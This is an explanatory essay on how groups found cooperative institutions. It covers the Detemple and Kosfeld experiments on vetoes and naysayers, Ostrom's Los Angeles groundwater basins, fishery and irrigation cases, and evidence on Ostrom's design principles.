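Suppose eleven players out of twelve have signed up. If they go ahead, each of them gets 21 points and the outsider gets 32. If one of them votes no and nobody then contributes, all twelve get 10. Most players voted yes in situations like this, but about a fifth always voted no when at least three-quarters of the group, but not everybody, had signed up. Detemple and Kosfeld call them naysayers. When everybody had joined, they voted for the institution at least 96% of the time, so they didn't object to the institution itself.

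Naysayers were about as common in large groups as in small ones, but under unanimity a single naysayer can block a proposal. Larger groups can therefore fail more often without their members being less cooperative. If a fifth of players are naysayers, three randomly chosen participants will include at least one about half the time, seven will do so about four times in five, and eleven about nine times in ten. In the experiment, among groups that voted on such proposals, 42% of the groups of four had a naysayer, compared with 77% of the groups of eight and 90% of the groups of twelve.

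In groups of four, a veto can still help if it persuades the outsider to join. After a group rejected an institution that covered most but not all of its players, a player who had stayed out signed up in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, but only 28% of the time in groups of eight and twelve. About nine in ten of the players who had already signed up did so again.

These rates make full membership very hard to reach in a large group. If players decided independently, everyone would sign up in the next round about 29% of the time in a group of four with one holdout. In a group of twelve, that would happen about 11% of the time with one holdout and about 1% with three.

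Detemple and Kosfeld argue that poor coordination cannot explain why there were more holdouts in larger groups, because it would make it harder for several holdouts to switch in the same round but would not make each one less likely to switch. They suggest that social pressure may weaken in larger groups, or that people find it easier to excuse themselves. But these explanations are hard to separate from poor coordination, because a holdout who expects two others to stay out has little reason to sign up when a naysayer will probably block the institution anyway. Holdouts in larger groups also underestimated more often how many others had signed up (68% of cases in groups of twelve, compared with 39% in groups of four). Yet learning that support was wider than they had thought didn't lead more of them to sign up.

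Under majority voting, a single member could no longer veto the institution. Detemple and Kosfeld doubt that this would solve the problem, because a group with no authority over its members cannot make the outvoted ones comply. They note that the European emissions trading system uses majority votes, but has existing institutions behind it.

### Three reports of the same experiment

Detemple and Kosfeld reported on these 308 players three times, and some of the figures seem to disagree. In their April 2025 working paper, they state that founding is "about 45% more likely to fail" in larger groups. That figure compares failure rates, which rose from 59% of proposals in groups of four to 85% in groups of eight and 89% in groups of twelve. The change looks much larger when measured by successes, because the chance that a proposal passed fell by about two-thirds.

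The published article gives both 39% and 41% as the success rate in groups of four. The 39% figure covers all 280 rounds, while the 41% figure leaves out the twelve rounds in which nobody signed up.

An earlier version, *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation* (2023), reports votes on proposals that exactly three-quarters of the group had agreed to join. Groups of four approved 44% of these, groups of eight 10% and groups of twelve 6%. The published figures of 44%, 11% and 13% also include proposals that only one or two players had declined to join. Groups of twelve approved 28% of proposals with a single player missing, so they did not reject all partial institutions equally often, but the 28% comes from only eight groups.

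### Minimum participation rules

Under the unanimity rule, each participant could decide how many people had to join before he would vote yes, and anyone who voted no was in effect requiring everybody to join. A minimum participation threshold would set that number beforehand. The sign-ups in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment give a rough idea of how often an institution might have formed under different thresholds. In groups of twelve, a threshold of twelve would have produced one in at most 5 of the 220 rounds. A threshold of nine, with no later vote, would have produced one in 99 rounds (45%), about four times as often as one actually formed. In groups of eight, a threshold of six would have raised the share of rounds with an institution from 15% to 43%.

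These figures assume that people would have signed up just as often without a veto, but they might not have. Naysayers could join safely because they knew they could still block the institution, and without that power some would have stayed out. When the threshold is below full membership, players also know that the group can manage without them, which tempts them to stay out. A threshold of twelve removes this temptation but gives every player a veto, and vetoes kept the large groups from founding the institution.

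Founders might instead require less of each member. In an experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014), groups of ten could choose a minimum contribution for members. Detemple and Kosfeld report that this arrangement did no better than an institution that required members to contribute everything.

### From students to organisations

These percentages aren't forecasts, so the 15% success rate for groups of eight doesn't mean that eight companies have a 15% chance of reaching an agreement. The effect of the veto is more likely to apply outside the experiments, because it requires only that every participant can block the institution and that some would rather have no institution than tolerate an outsider. It is uncertain whether organisations have that preference.

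Acting on resentment cost the students little money. A point in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment was worth €0.60, and only one randomly chosen round of the 20 was paid out. A player who gave up eleven points by vetoing an institution lost about €6.60 if that round counted, or 33 cents on average. A board with millions at stake might tolerate a free-rider more readily, as the Amsterdam groups did when the public good was worth more. But the outsider's extra points did not harm the students, while a company that accepts limits may lose customers to a competitor that stays free. The company may therefore have a commercial reason to cast the same veto.

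The students also couldn't talk to each other. They sat in a video call with cameras and microphones off and learned only how many others had signed up. Negotiators can find out who is holding out, ask why and offer better terms, which might overcome some of the reluctance that stopped the larger groups. But they also have more to settle. The experimenters had already fixed the cost, the required contribution and flawless enforcement, so the students only had to say yes or no. Companies would have to bargain over all of this, and their lawyers might advise against signing some of it.

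Organisations usually decide through committees, which may help them found such institutions. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022), individuals and teams voted on whether their group should use formal penalties or leave punishment to its members. The teams behaved more efficiently than the individuals. But they were choosing penalties for a group they already belonged to, which is easier than deciding whether to submit to a group at all.

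Finally, the players in the founding experiments were identical, so losing any one of them mattered equally. In an industry with one dominant firm, that firm may be pivotal while a dozen small ones are not, and the others may care much more about its absence. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) studied groups of four whose members differed in how much they had and stood to gain. Detemple and Kosfeld report that a common binding commitment still worked better in those groups than letting members make individual commitments.

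## How did communities build such institutions in practice?

Unlike the players in the founding experiments, water users in three groundwater basins near Los Angeles had to write their own rules, which took them from the 1930s to the 1960s. According to Inkstain's *book week hat tip elinor ostrom* (2016), a water writer's blog post, traditional histories leave out most of this process and recount only that people were pumping too much, so they got together and agreed to pump less. Ostrom described how they got together in a 1965 doctoral dissertation and again in *Governing the Commons*.

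### The pumping race

A groundwater basin is a bed of sand and gravel that holds water. Rain and streams refill it, and the average amount that flows in each year is its safe yield. If pumpers take more than this for long enough, the gravel compacts and can never hold as much again. Near the coast, seawater also seeps in and ruins the wells. The three basins were worth protecting. In 1985, pumping an acre-foot of water (enough to cover an acre one foot deep) cost about $134, while the same amount of imported water cost $240 wholesale. The basins also stored water for times of peak demand. Replacing West Basin's storage with water towers would have cost about $3 billion.

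California law encouraged people to pump too much groundwater. Landowners above a basin could use its water on their own land, and had to share any shortage in proportion. Cities and water companies that supplied customers elsewhere, known as appropriators, could take only the surplus, and in a shortage the newest of them had to stop first. But anyone who openly took non-surplus water for five years acquired a right that overrode the others. Nobody knew the safe yield or how much the neighbours were pumping, so they couldn't tell whether a surplus existed. A landowner who sued while there was still a surplus would lose, but if he waited too long, his rivals might already have acquired the overriding right.

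Lawyers therefore advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their pumping later. A pumper who held back left more water for his neighbours and weakened his own legal claim.

### Raymond Basin: a lawsuit and a shared cut

Raymond Basin is inland and covers 40 square miles. Its users had been pumping more than the safe yield since 1913. The city of Pasadena took as much water as the other 30 or so producers combined. Like the large member in Olson's theory, it did more than its share from 1914 to 1923, capturing floodwater and letting it soak into the ground, where its neighbours could pump it too. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to do this alone. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut in pumping with the other producers, but failed, and in 1937 it sued them.

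The court asked a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, to survey the basin. The draft report, which took until March 1943 and cost about $53,000, gave all the producers the same figures for the first time. It put the safe yield at 21,900 acre-feet a year and actual pumping at 29,400, so the producers had to cut their pumping by about a quarter.

The lawsuit had also changed what would happen if they failed to agree. Instead of the race continuing, a judge would decide who had to cut back, and nobody could predict which legal doctrine he would apply. Ostrom illustrated the choice with rounded figures, in acre-feet a year.

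| | Landowners | Appropriators |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping before the case | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the appropriators | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

The total is 22,000 however the case ends, so a settlement could not give both sides more water. But it could spare them the risk of a ruinous judgment and the expense of a long trial.

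Within six months of the report, the parties had drafted a settlement, and all but two of the 32 had signed it. One attorney represented 16 of them, which helped. The parties agreed that each had been taking non-surplus water at the expense of all the others, so their rights were equally good and they should all cut back by the same proportion. Lawyers called this "mutual prescription". One of the two holdouts signed later. The other, the California-Michigan Land and Water Company, never did. The judge adopted the settlement anyway in December 1944, and the company appealed and lost.

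The judgment gave each party a fixed share of the safe yield, which it could lease or sell. The court appointed the Division of Water Resources as watermaster to measure what everyone pumped. The parties paid two-thirds of the watermaster's costs and the state paid the rest.

### West Basin: signing only if others sign

West Basin was a harder case. It had about 500 pumpers and no dominant one, although 19 of them took about 85% of the water. It also lies on the coast, where wells began turning salty in the early 1940s. Many producers further inland believed this was a local problem.

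In 1943, nine coastal cities arranged a study with the United States Geological Survey and the county's flood control district. The study found in 1944 that seawater had entered wells all along the coast and that nothing underground would stop it from spreading. The main water producers met that December, and within months they had formed the West Basin Water Association. Its dues were modest and roughly proportional to how much each member pumped. The association could not order anybody to pump less, but it hired an engineer to look for other sources of water, opened its minutes to members and sent out a weekly newsletter.

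Two water companies and the city of Torrance filed a lawsuit in October 1945, hoping to copy the Raymond settlement. The state's survey again took years (Ostrom gives both four and seven) and put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet. By 1952, the basin's users were pumping 90,000, so a court following the report would have ordered them to cut by two-thirds. Even supporters of a shared cut thought a cut that large was impossible.

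The association asked a committee of six attorneys and five engineers to find an alternative. The engineers judged that pumpers could manage a cut of 25% to 30% without serious economic harm. The committee looked for a formula that would produce such a cut and settled on each party's rights as they had stood in 1949, which added up to about 64,000 acre-feet. Its members still represented their own employers, but they had to report to the whole association every quarter, so anyone who stalled would do so in front of respected colleagues.

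Under the committee's interim agreement, producers who signed did not have to cut back until the holders of at least 80% of the 1949 rights had signed and the court had approved the agreement, so nobody risked cutting back alone. By November 1954, the holders of 82.5% had signed. Water levels then rose in almost all of the basin.

Two large producers stayed out. One was the California Water Service Company, which had helped start the lawsuit and had paid much of its cost. The company had stopped increasing its pumping after 1944 because it assumed the lawsuit protected its position. Others kept increasing theirs until 1949, and the new formula rewarded them for it. The company refused to sign but kept to its allocation anyway.

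By 1960 the city of Hawthorne was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its allocation. This saved it at least $100,000 during the interim agreement, while its neighbours paid for expensive imported water and the water table under the city kept falling. Hawthorne's leaders believed that a city's households should come before industry and that the agreement favoured the oil companies and other industrial users, so they didn't think of themselves as free-riders. The association tried to persuade them by sending envoys and putting the mayor on its executive committee, but failed.

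Hawthorne could have blocked the agreement if it had needed everyone's consent, as in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment. It didn't, so the others went ahead, and in August 1961 the court turned a final version, signed by the holders of 82% of the rights, into a judgment that bound every party to the case. Hawthorne appealed, lost, and reduced its pumping. Unlike an outsider in the founding game, it could free-ride for only about seven years.

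### Central Basin: learning from the neighbours

The producers in Central Basin, next to West Basin, had watched all this. They formed an association in 1950 and hired the West Basin association's part-time director to run it. They then paid a private engineering firm to survey the basin and agreed on the kind of settlement they wanted before anyone went to court. They kept the smallest pumpers out of the case. The table compares the three basins. Its cost figure for Raymond is based on Ostrom's remark that West Basin's case cost ten times as much.

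| | Raymond | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers involved | 32 | about 500 | about 750 |
| Lawsuit filed | 1937 | 1945 | 1962 |
| Years from lawsuit to agreed cuts | 7 | 9 | less than 1 |
| Size of the cut | about 25% | about 30% | about 20% |
| Final judgment | 1944 | 1961 | 1965 |
| Cost of the case | about $300,000 | $3 million | $450,000 |

Central Basin's case cost about $600 per producer, compared with about $6,000 in West Basin. Experience was probably not the only reason, since Central Basin needed a smaller cut and had much less coastline to defend.

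### The watermaster and the power to tax

Each year, the watermaster in each basin sent every party a list of what all the others had pumped. It could check the meters, but it preferred not to police the parties and left them to sue one another. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allocation for several years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the company's conduct, and the company soon complied. Ostrom counted a combined 107 years of operation across the three basins by 1990 and found violations insignificant. In 1985, monitoring cost $3.00 per acre-foot of water rights in Raymond Basin and $2.40 in West Basin.

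The cuts alone could not save West Basin, whose users were still entitled to pump about twice the safe yield. Engineers had shown that a line of wells along the coast could hold back the sea by injecting fresh water, but the wells needed funding. No existing agency had the right boundaries and powers, and the producers were wary of handing control to a large one. In September 1954, representatives of 45 agencies met to discuss a new law, and a committee of twelve drafted it. The legislature passed it in 1955. It let residents create a replenishment district, which could tax pumping and spend the money on refilling a basin. Creating one required signatures from 10% of registered voters, agreed limits on the district's taxes, the state water department's approval of its boundaries, and a majority in a special election.

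West Basin's producers first planned a district of their own. Sharing one with Central Basin would spread the cost, but Central Basin was larger, had not yet limited its pumping, and might outvote them. The two basins' associations agreed on a seven-page proposal that set out what the district would do, how it would work with existing agencies, and which taxes it could not use. Voters approved the district by about four to one in November 1959.

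The district had only two employees at first and contracted out most of its work. When its supplier of imported water raised prices in 1966, the district negotiated for treated wastewater instead. By 1987 the wastewater cost $8 an acre-foot, compared with $153 for the imported water.

Building these institutions took a great deal of effort. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) opens with an account of West Basin, home to 250,000 people, that lists studies, committee meetings, mass meetings, parades and elections.

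### Ostrom's explanation

Members in these basins founded their institutions in a series of steps, and the first ones required little of them. Ostrom thought that the second-order problem looks harder than it is when theorists treat the founding as a single large step. Going to a meeting or paying modest dues committed nobody to pump less, but it gave members information they could use straight away and showed them who else was willing to contribute. Each step changed the incentives for the next. By the time members had to consider a lawsuit or a tax, they had shared facts, a place to negotiate and some experience of working together.

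She also questioned the distinction between creating an institution and reforming one. A basin without limits on pumping still has a rule that everyone may pump as much as they like. Founding an institution therefore means changing existing rules, which people can do one at a time. Whether a change is difficult depends on the rule and the political system around it.

This account fits the early steps better than the later ones. The lawsuits were slow and expensive, and a few large producers started them. Pasadena paid more than its proportionate share, as Olson would have predicted. The California Water Service Company also paid heavily, and it ended up with a smaller share of the water than some producers who had limited their pumping less. Ostrom also worked backwards from known successes, and a study or an association can look like the first of many steps only after the others have followed.

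### What the state supplied

The producers had outside help. A court made them parties to a case with or without their consent, and its judgment bound even those who refused to sign. Public agencies surveyed the basins and served as watermaster. The state paid a third of the cost of such litigation, and its legislature passed the law that allowed the district to tax.

Pasadena's experience in the 1930s shows how much this mattered. Its attempt to negotiate without a lawsuit failed, but once a lawsuit had produced a survey and the threat of a judgment, nearly all the same parties reached an agreement within six months. The survey and the threat came together, so it is hard to say which made the difference. Either way, a government that could enforce the parties' promises already existed, so the basins are not an example of people escaping from Hobbes's circle.

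But the parties, not officials, designed the institutions. They invented mutual prescription, chose the size of the cuts in West and Central Basins, and helped draft the law that created the district. Judges approved what the parties had negotiated. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, note that Ostrom and her former student William Blomquist later wrote specifically about the role of state courts. The producers' rule-making can fairly be called "self-organised", but most of their power to enforce the rules came from outside the group.

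### How the basins have fared

When Blomquist returned to the basins in the 1980s, he found the institutions still working and the basins in substantially better condition. He estimated that water there cost about $185 to $236 an acre-foot in 1985, including the cost of managing the basins. Replacing all the groundwater with imports would have raised the cost to about $740 to $750. All three basins still had watermaster reports in the mid-2010s, some seventy years after the Raymond judgment. Institutions that their members could evade or ignore would probably not have lasted so long, though survival alone does not prove good condition.

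Most of California did not follow their example. CEnREP's *Collective Management of Groundwater* (2018) describes a dataset of 445 groundwater basins, of which 69% had no constraint on access, 24% had a management plan and only 7% had rights fixed by a court. Court cases are slow and costly, the court must notify every landowner in writing, and any landowner who disagrees can appeal. A management plan needs only the support of a majority of a group of users. Since 2014, state law has required local agencies in the more heavily used basins to set up bodies to manage their groundwater.

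### The same tools without the early steps

San Bernardino County, north-east of Los Angeles, had the same courts and laws as the West and Central Basins. Its Mojave Water Agency, created in 1960 to bring in water from northern California, hired James Krieger, a lawyer who had worked on those basins' cases. In 1966 the agency began a lawsuit to settle water rights across the whole region.

The region had fifteen basins, some connected and some not, in a county larger than any of nine American states. The region's water users disagreed about the facts and had no voluntary association in which to argue about them. In 1964 the agency called the overdraft of the Mojave River basins an "unquestionable fact", while the state water department denied that two of the large sub-basins were in overdraft. The agency negotiated mainly with producers who pumped 500 acre-feet a year or more, and the many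 small pumpers resented it. After several recall elections, the agency suspended the case in 1974. When Ostrom wrote in 1990, nobody had limited pumping, and the 50,800 acre-feet of northern water the region was entitled to each year went to other users.

Ostrom concluded that the agency had tried to solve a varied set of problems at once, with a single organisation, before people agreed on what was wrong. This is some of the best evidence for her view of small steps, because the legal tools were the same. However, the region was also far larger and more complicated, so the comparison is imperfect.

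### Fisheries that could not keep newcomers out

At Bodrum in Turkey, about 400 fishers worked an inshore fishery in 1983. The government had encouraged some of them to build trawlers in the 1970s and then rarely enforced a ban on trawling within three miles of the shore. Early profits attracted more boats, until the fleet was spending more than it earned. A local cooperative tried to mediate but had disappeared by 1983. Six groups, from trawler crews to charter boats, competed for the same fish, and almost any limit would have favoured one group's equipment over another's. The larger fishery in the Bay of Izmir had the same problem. Neither fishery had a forum that brought the groups together, or an easy way to make an agreement binding.

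The fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka had good rules for sharing its beach. There was room for only two of the half-mile nets at a time, so the owners took turns in a fixed order that gave everyone a chance at the best place and hour. Paul Alexander, whose research Ostrom relied on, saw no disputes over the order in two years, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay. But the villagers could not limit the number of nets. A 1933 law was supposed to freeze it, at 32 in Mawelle. Then a new road and an ice factory made fresh fish much more valuable, and by 1945 there were 71 nets.

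Officials agreed in 1946 to stop registering nets at 77, but people with money or political friends still got new ones registered. In the mid-1960s two faction leaders used their connections with politicians to add 24 more. The other owners tried to shut these nets out by restarting the rotation before the new nets' turn came. A brawl broke out at sea in 1966, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets could be used. By 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year.

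Hawthorne, California, and faction leaders in Mawelle, Sri Lanka, each defied a limit that most users wanted. A court enforced the limit in Hawthorne, while Sri Lankan authorities helped people break the one in Mawelle.

### Gal Oya: organisers from outside

Most farmers on Sri Lanka's large irrigation schemes were poor settlers from different places, with little reason to trust one another or the officials who controlled the water. At Kirindi Oya, a scheme of about 2,500 acres, farmers flooded their fields to reduce weeding and took water illegally when they could. The authorities pursued none of the roughly 200 reports of theft they received.

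The left bank of the Gal Oya scheme was in a similar state in the late 1970s. Engineers had designed it to water about 65,000 acres, but its channels had broken banks and were filled with silt, and one observer called it a "hydrological nightmare". Most farmers upstream were Sinhalese, while most at the far end, where water often didn't arrive, were Tamil. The official plan was to test a single model of farmer organisation on all 19,000 farmers within four years.

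A Sri Lankan research institute and a team from Cornell University rejected this plan. They recruited unemployed graduates from farming families, trained them for about six weeks and sent them to live in the area. An organiser first visited each farmer along a channel to ask about his problems, then helped small groups with a particular job, such as clearing silt or mending a gate. The farmers, usually 12 to 15 of them, formed an organisation and chose a representative by consensus only after they had worked together. These small organisations later joined into larger ones along each canal, and eventually into a committee that discussed policy with officials. The project needed free labour from the farmers, and the team used this need to persuade the engineers to consult them.

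On one channel in January 1983, fifteen Tamil and twelve Sinhalese farmers spent three days cutting out tree roots that had blocked the water for about twenty years. Their work brought another 1,000 acres under cultivation. In a later survey, 77% of farmers reported no conflict over water on their channel during 1985. The share who rated channel clearing as poor fell from 80% before the organisations existed to 6% in 1986.

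The survey had no comparison group, and the project was also repairing canals, which would have reduced conflict on its own. The work started near the head of the system, where water is easier to get. Farmers finished only 30% to 60% of the field channels, and they resented digging without pay while private contractors made good profits. About 95% of the organisers left for permanent jobs. Still, repairs alone don't explain why farmers upstream began letting water through to people they had distrusted for years.

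Ostrom doubted that the farmers or the officials could have started this by themselves. The project paid the organisers, so the farmers did not have to. The farmers then followed much the same sequence as the Californians, from small shared jobs to larger organisations. But no court backed them, and their rights depended on whoever ran the irrigation department. Ostrom classed Gal Oya as fragile because new engineers who thought that farmers had little to offer could undo it.

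## Which conditions favour founding, and which rules keep an institution alive?

The farmers at Gal Oya created organisations that worked, yet Ostrom classed those organisations as fragile. Founding an institution and keeping it going are separate problems. Ostrom's variables for self-organisation describe the circumstances in which people are likely to create rules for a shared resource, while her eight design principles describe institutions that had already lasted from a century to more than a thousand years. Some features of these institutions may have been missing or unimportant when they began, so the principles may not suit founders, although readers often take them as instructions for founding.

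### What makes founding likely

Ostrom (2009), in *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems*, proposed that users of a shared resource will probably organise when most of them, and their leaders, expect the benefits of managing it to exceed the costs of creating better rules. Users may fear that others will cheat, which makes the benefits less certain. Ostrom noted that many groups, though not all, have invested the time and energy to organise, whereas Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users are trapped into overusing the resource and will never make that investment.

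For a single user, the condition can be written as

benefit under the new rules − benefit under the present rules > cost of founding + income lost at first + cost of upkeep.

Suppose ten farmers share a canal and consider taking water in turns. The seven downstream would each gain 50 units, while the three upstream, who now take as much as they like, would each lose 20. If founding and upkeep cost each farmer 10, each downstream farmer would have a net gain of 40 and each upstream farmer a net loss of 30. A majority would vote for the change, but they would also need a way to make the upstream farmers comply. If the change requires everyone's consent, the seven would have to pay the three at least 90 in total. Each of the seven would pay about 13, which is less than the 40 they would gain. But if the downstream farmers expect so much theft that taking turns would bring each of them less than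 the 10 it costs, nobody has a reason to support the change.

Researchers can rarely measure what users expect to gain or lose, so Ostrom listed ten observable features that should affect these expectations.

| Feature | Founding is more likely when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the resource | It is moderate | A huge forest is expensive to mark out and watch, and a tiny one yields too little |
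| State of the resource | Users notice some scarcity | They see no need to manage something that looks plentiful or is already exhausted |
| Predictability | It is high | Users can estimate what a rule would achieve |
| Mobility | It is low | Trees and lake water are easier to watch than wildlife or a river |
| Number of users | It is small, in most cases | Fewer people are easier to bring together |
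| Leadership | Respected people have organised something before | They already have the skills and the standing |
| Norms and trust | Users expect one another to keep promises | Agreements take less bargaining and less checking |
| Knowledge | Users understand the resource and how they affect one another | They spend less on working out what to do |
| Importance | Users depend on the resource or value it highly | The effort is worth making |
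| Freedom to make rules | No higher authority interferes | Users can reach agreement and keep out intruders at less cost |

Some of the evidence that leadership helps groups organise comes from 48 irrigation systems in the Indian states of Karnataka and Rajasthan, where farmers were much more likely to organise if the community had college graduates and influential elders. On Easter Island, a lack of knowledge may have been fatal. The resource grew back slowly while the population rose quickly, so the islanders may not have realised how little they could safely take.

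Ostrom stressed that the effect of each of these features depends on the others, so counting how many a group has is not enough to judge whether it is likely to found an institution. For example, a larger group has more difficulty reaching an agreement, but it can more easily supply the people or money needed to guard an extensive forest. One study of forest groups found that contributions towards hired guards were highest in groups of 40 to 100 households.

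Inequality can also help or hinder an institution. A rich member who stands to gain a lot may pay for most of it, as Pasadena did for a time in Raymond Basin. In other groups, inequality has led to conflict and mistrust. Poor users have more reason to protect a resource they live on, but they are less able to give up income while it recovers. Owning land may likewise give a household the means to contribute but less need to do so. The degree of inequality probably matters less than whether the group's richest members need the resource and would gain from the proposed rules.

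### Founding and success in 176 forests

*The Problem of Institutional Fit* (Epstein, Apetrei and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the circumstances that favour founding also favour success. It uses records collected between 1993 and 2011 on 176 forests in seven countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. In 112 of these forests, local users had made all the rules for the most important forest products. The study counted a forest as successful if foresters judged its vegetation density and species variety to be at least typical of the area.

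| | Users were more likely to have made the rules | User-made rules were more likely to go with a healthy forest |
|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Under 100 households | Over 100 households |
| Size of forest | Under 250 hectares | Over 200 hectares |
| Markets | Nearby | Further away |
| People | More literate, more of them owning land | More dependent on the forest for subsistence, some with a college education |

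Small groups may find it easier to agree on rules, while large ones can spread the burden of enforcing them over more households. If so, the groups most likely to found an institution differ from those most likely to make it work. The results for markets, literacy, land and education are weaker than those for size, and Epstein and colleagues offer them only as leads for further research.

A machine-learning model sorted the forests using a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It correctly identified whether users had made the rules in 71% of the forests left out of its training. Guessing "yes" for every forest would have been right 64% of the time, so knowing these circumstances helps only a little in predicting which groups will found an institution.

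The pattern may also have other causes. Governments in Nepal and Uganda restrict where communities may manage forests and can keep the larger or more valuable ones for themselves, so small forests may have local rules because officials allowed them there. Large forests may stay healthier than small ones whoever manages them. The records also show only who had made the rules in force at the time of the visit, so a group that had founded an institution and then lost it would look much like one that had never tried.

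### The eight design principles

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom summarised what long-lasting institutions had in common in eight general principles. She had looked for specific rules that they shared but found none. For example, some divided water by the hour and others by the acre. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected many of the examples below.

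1. Clear boundaries: users know who may take from the resource and where it ends. Villagers who manage inshore fisheries often limit the catch mainly by keeping outsiders away.
2. Rules that fit local conditions and match burdens to benefits. Many lobster fisheries ban the taking of egg-bearing females, which works because the eggs are visible on the belly. The same rule is hard to enforce for fish, which carry their eggs inside. At Huayncotas in the Andes, farmers help maintain the canals in proportion to the land they irrigate.
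3. Participation: most people who live under the rules can help change them. In Japan's Nishikanbara Land Improvement District, groups of water users revise their own daily rules.
4. Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them. Households around Jylachitti Forest in Nepal paid two guards and supervised their work. Local authorities paid the guards at nearby Dhulikhel Forest, where users had no such control and people began taking too much timber.
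5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or number of offences. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had such a scale on paper, but only the one that applied it strictly managed its forest well.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Traditional fishers at Chilika Lake in India had no effective way to resolve their conflict with newcomers, and in 1999 it ended in violence in which four people were shot.
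7. Recognition by the state, or at least no interference with the users' right to organise. Slovakia's *Urbar*, a durable system of community forestry, probably disappeared because of the country's change to socialism, according to Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*.
8. Nesting: in larger systems, small organisations belong to bigger ones. Traditional irrigation systems often have a group for each branch of the canal within an organisation for the whole, much like the one that farmers built at Gal Oya.

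Several of these principles address the problems of commitment and monitoring that founders face. Boundaries assure a user who restrains himself that outsiders won't take what he leaves, and monitoring lets him see whether his neighbours are restraining themselves too. A small fine for a first offence shows the offender and his neighbours that somebody noticed, without driving out a member who made a mistake or had a desperate year. It may seem too weak to deter a farmer in a drought. Such a fine may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the group has to rely more on the heavier penalties for repeated offences.

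### Do institutions with these features do better?

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and rated each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged 2.33, so most of the opposition came from theoretical work rather than fieldwork.

They also examined 77 individual cases, after splitting three of the principles in two to make eleven. The table shows how many cases had reports of successful long-term management, out of those with enough information to judge.

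| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Burdens match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
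| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| State recognises the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nesting | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common where a given principle was present than where it was absent. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for every principle except nesting, which narrowly missed it. The accountability of monitors had the strongest association with success. But several rows are based on few cases, and Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers had chosen to record. Researchers who already considered an institution successful may have looked harder for the features that are supposed to explain its success.

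These counts cover one principle at a time, but successful institutions usually have many of them. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which excluded cases with serious conflict or distrust even if the resource was healthy. The 39 successes averaged 8.7 of the eleven features, and the 30 failures averaged 4.3. No single feature was enough for success. Successes often combined rules that suited local conditions with burdens that matched benefits, while failures rarely did. The most useful combination also varied with the resource. A clearly defined group of users mattered more in fisheries, where the fish move around, and monitoring mattered more in forests and irrigation systems.

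Baggio and colleagues reused the earlier cases, so their results refine those of Cox and colleagues but don't independently confirm them. Only 27 cases had information on all eleven features, and the combinations linked to success changed when the researchers filled the gaps with different assumptions. Their finding that successful institutions have more of the features is therefore better supported than their findings about particular combinations.

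Vallury, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, avoided some of these gaps by collecting new data from 50 villages that share irrigation works. Field staff read each village's rules and minutes, then checked them in interviews and in separate discussions with men and women. How much the principles helped depended on the village's population and the area of water per household. According to Epstein and colleagues, the principles were more likely to contribute to success in small communities whose reservoirs were small relative to the population.

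In the forests, user-made rules did better in larger groups, so group size seems to have no single effect on how well an institution works. However, one study measured only the condition of the forest, while the other also measured trust, fairness and obedience to the rules. The Indian villages were also atypical, because all of them had written rules that a charity, the Foundation for Ecological Security, had helped design. Vallury and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made successes overrepresented in their sample. It also meant the sample included no villages where people had failed to found an institution.

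### Evidence from survivors

Ostrom derived the principles largely from institutions that had survived. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop research centre, still treats permanence across generations as a mark of success. Studying only survivors can mislead, because the institutions that died may have had the same features. Later reviews address much of this objection by including failures. In the table above, the row on clear groups of users compares 33 successes with 30 failures. But the reviews can include only failures that somebody studied. Neighbours who discussed a rota for two evenings and gave up would probably have left no trace, so the reviews lack the cases that could show what prevents founding.

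It is also hard to tell causes from effects. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were in trouble. Successful institutions, by contrast, may have guards and arbitrators because they have done well enough to afford them, which would make some of the principles partly a result of success.

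Gari and colleagues examined institutions of different ages in 54 papers. They concluded that Ostrom's eight principles were not a reliable way to diagnose those 15 years old or younger, because a weak institution may still adapt and a promising one may still fail. They also objected to treating survival as success, since an institution can last a long time while serving its members or managing its resource badly. Ostrom wanted more evidence before anyone called the principles necessary conditions. A new institution may therefore survive without all eight principles, or fail despite having them.

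### Power, markets and scale

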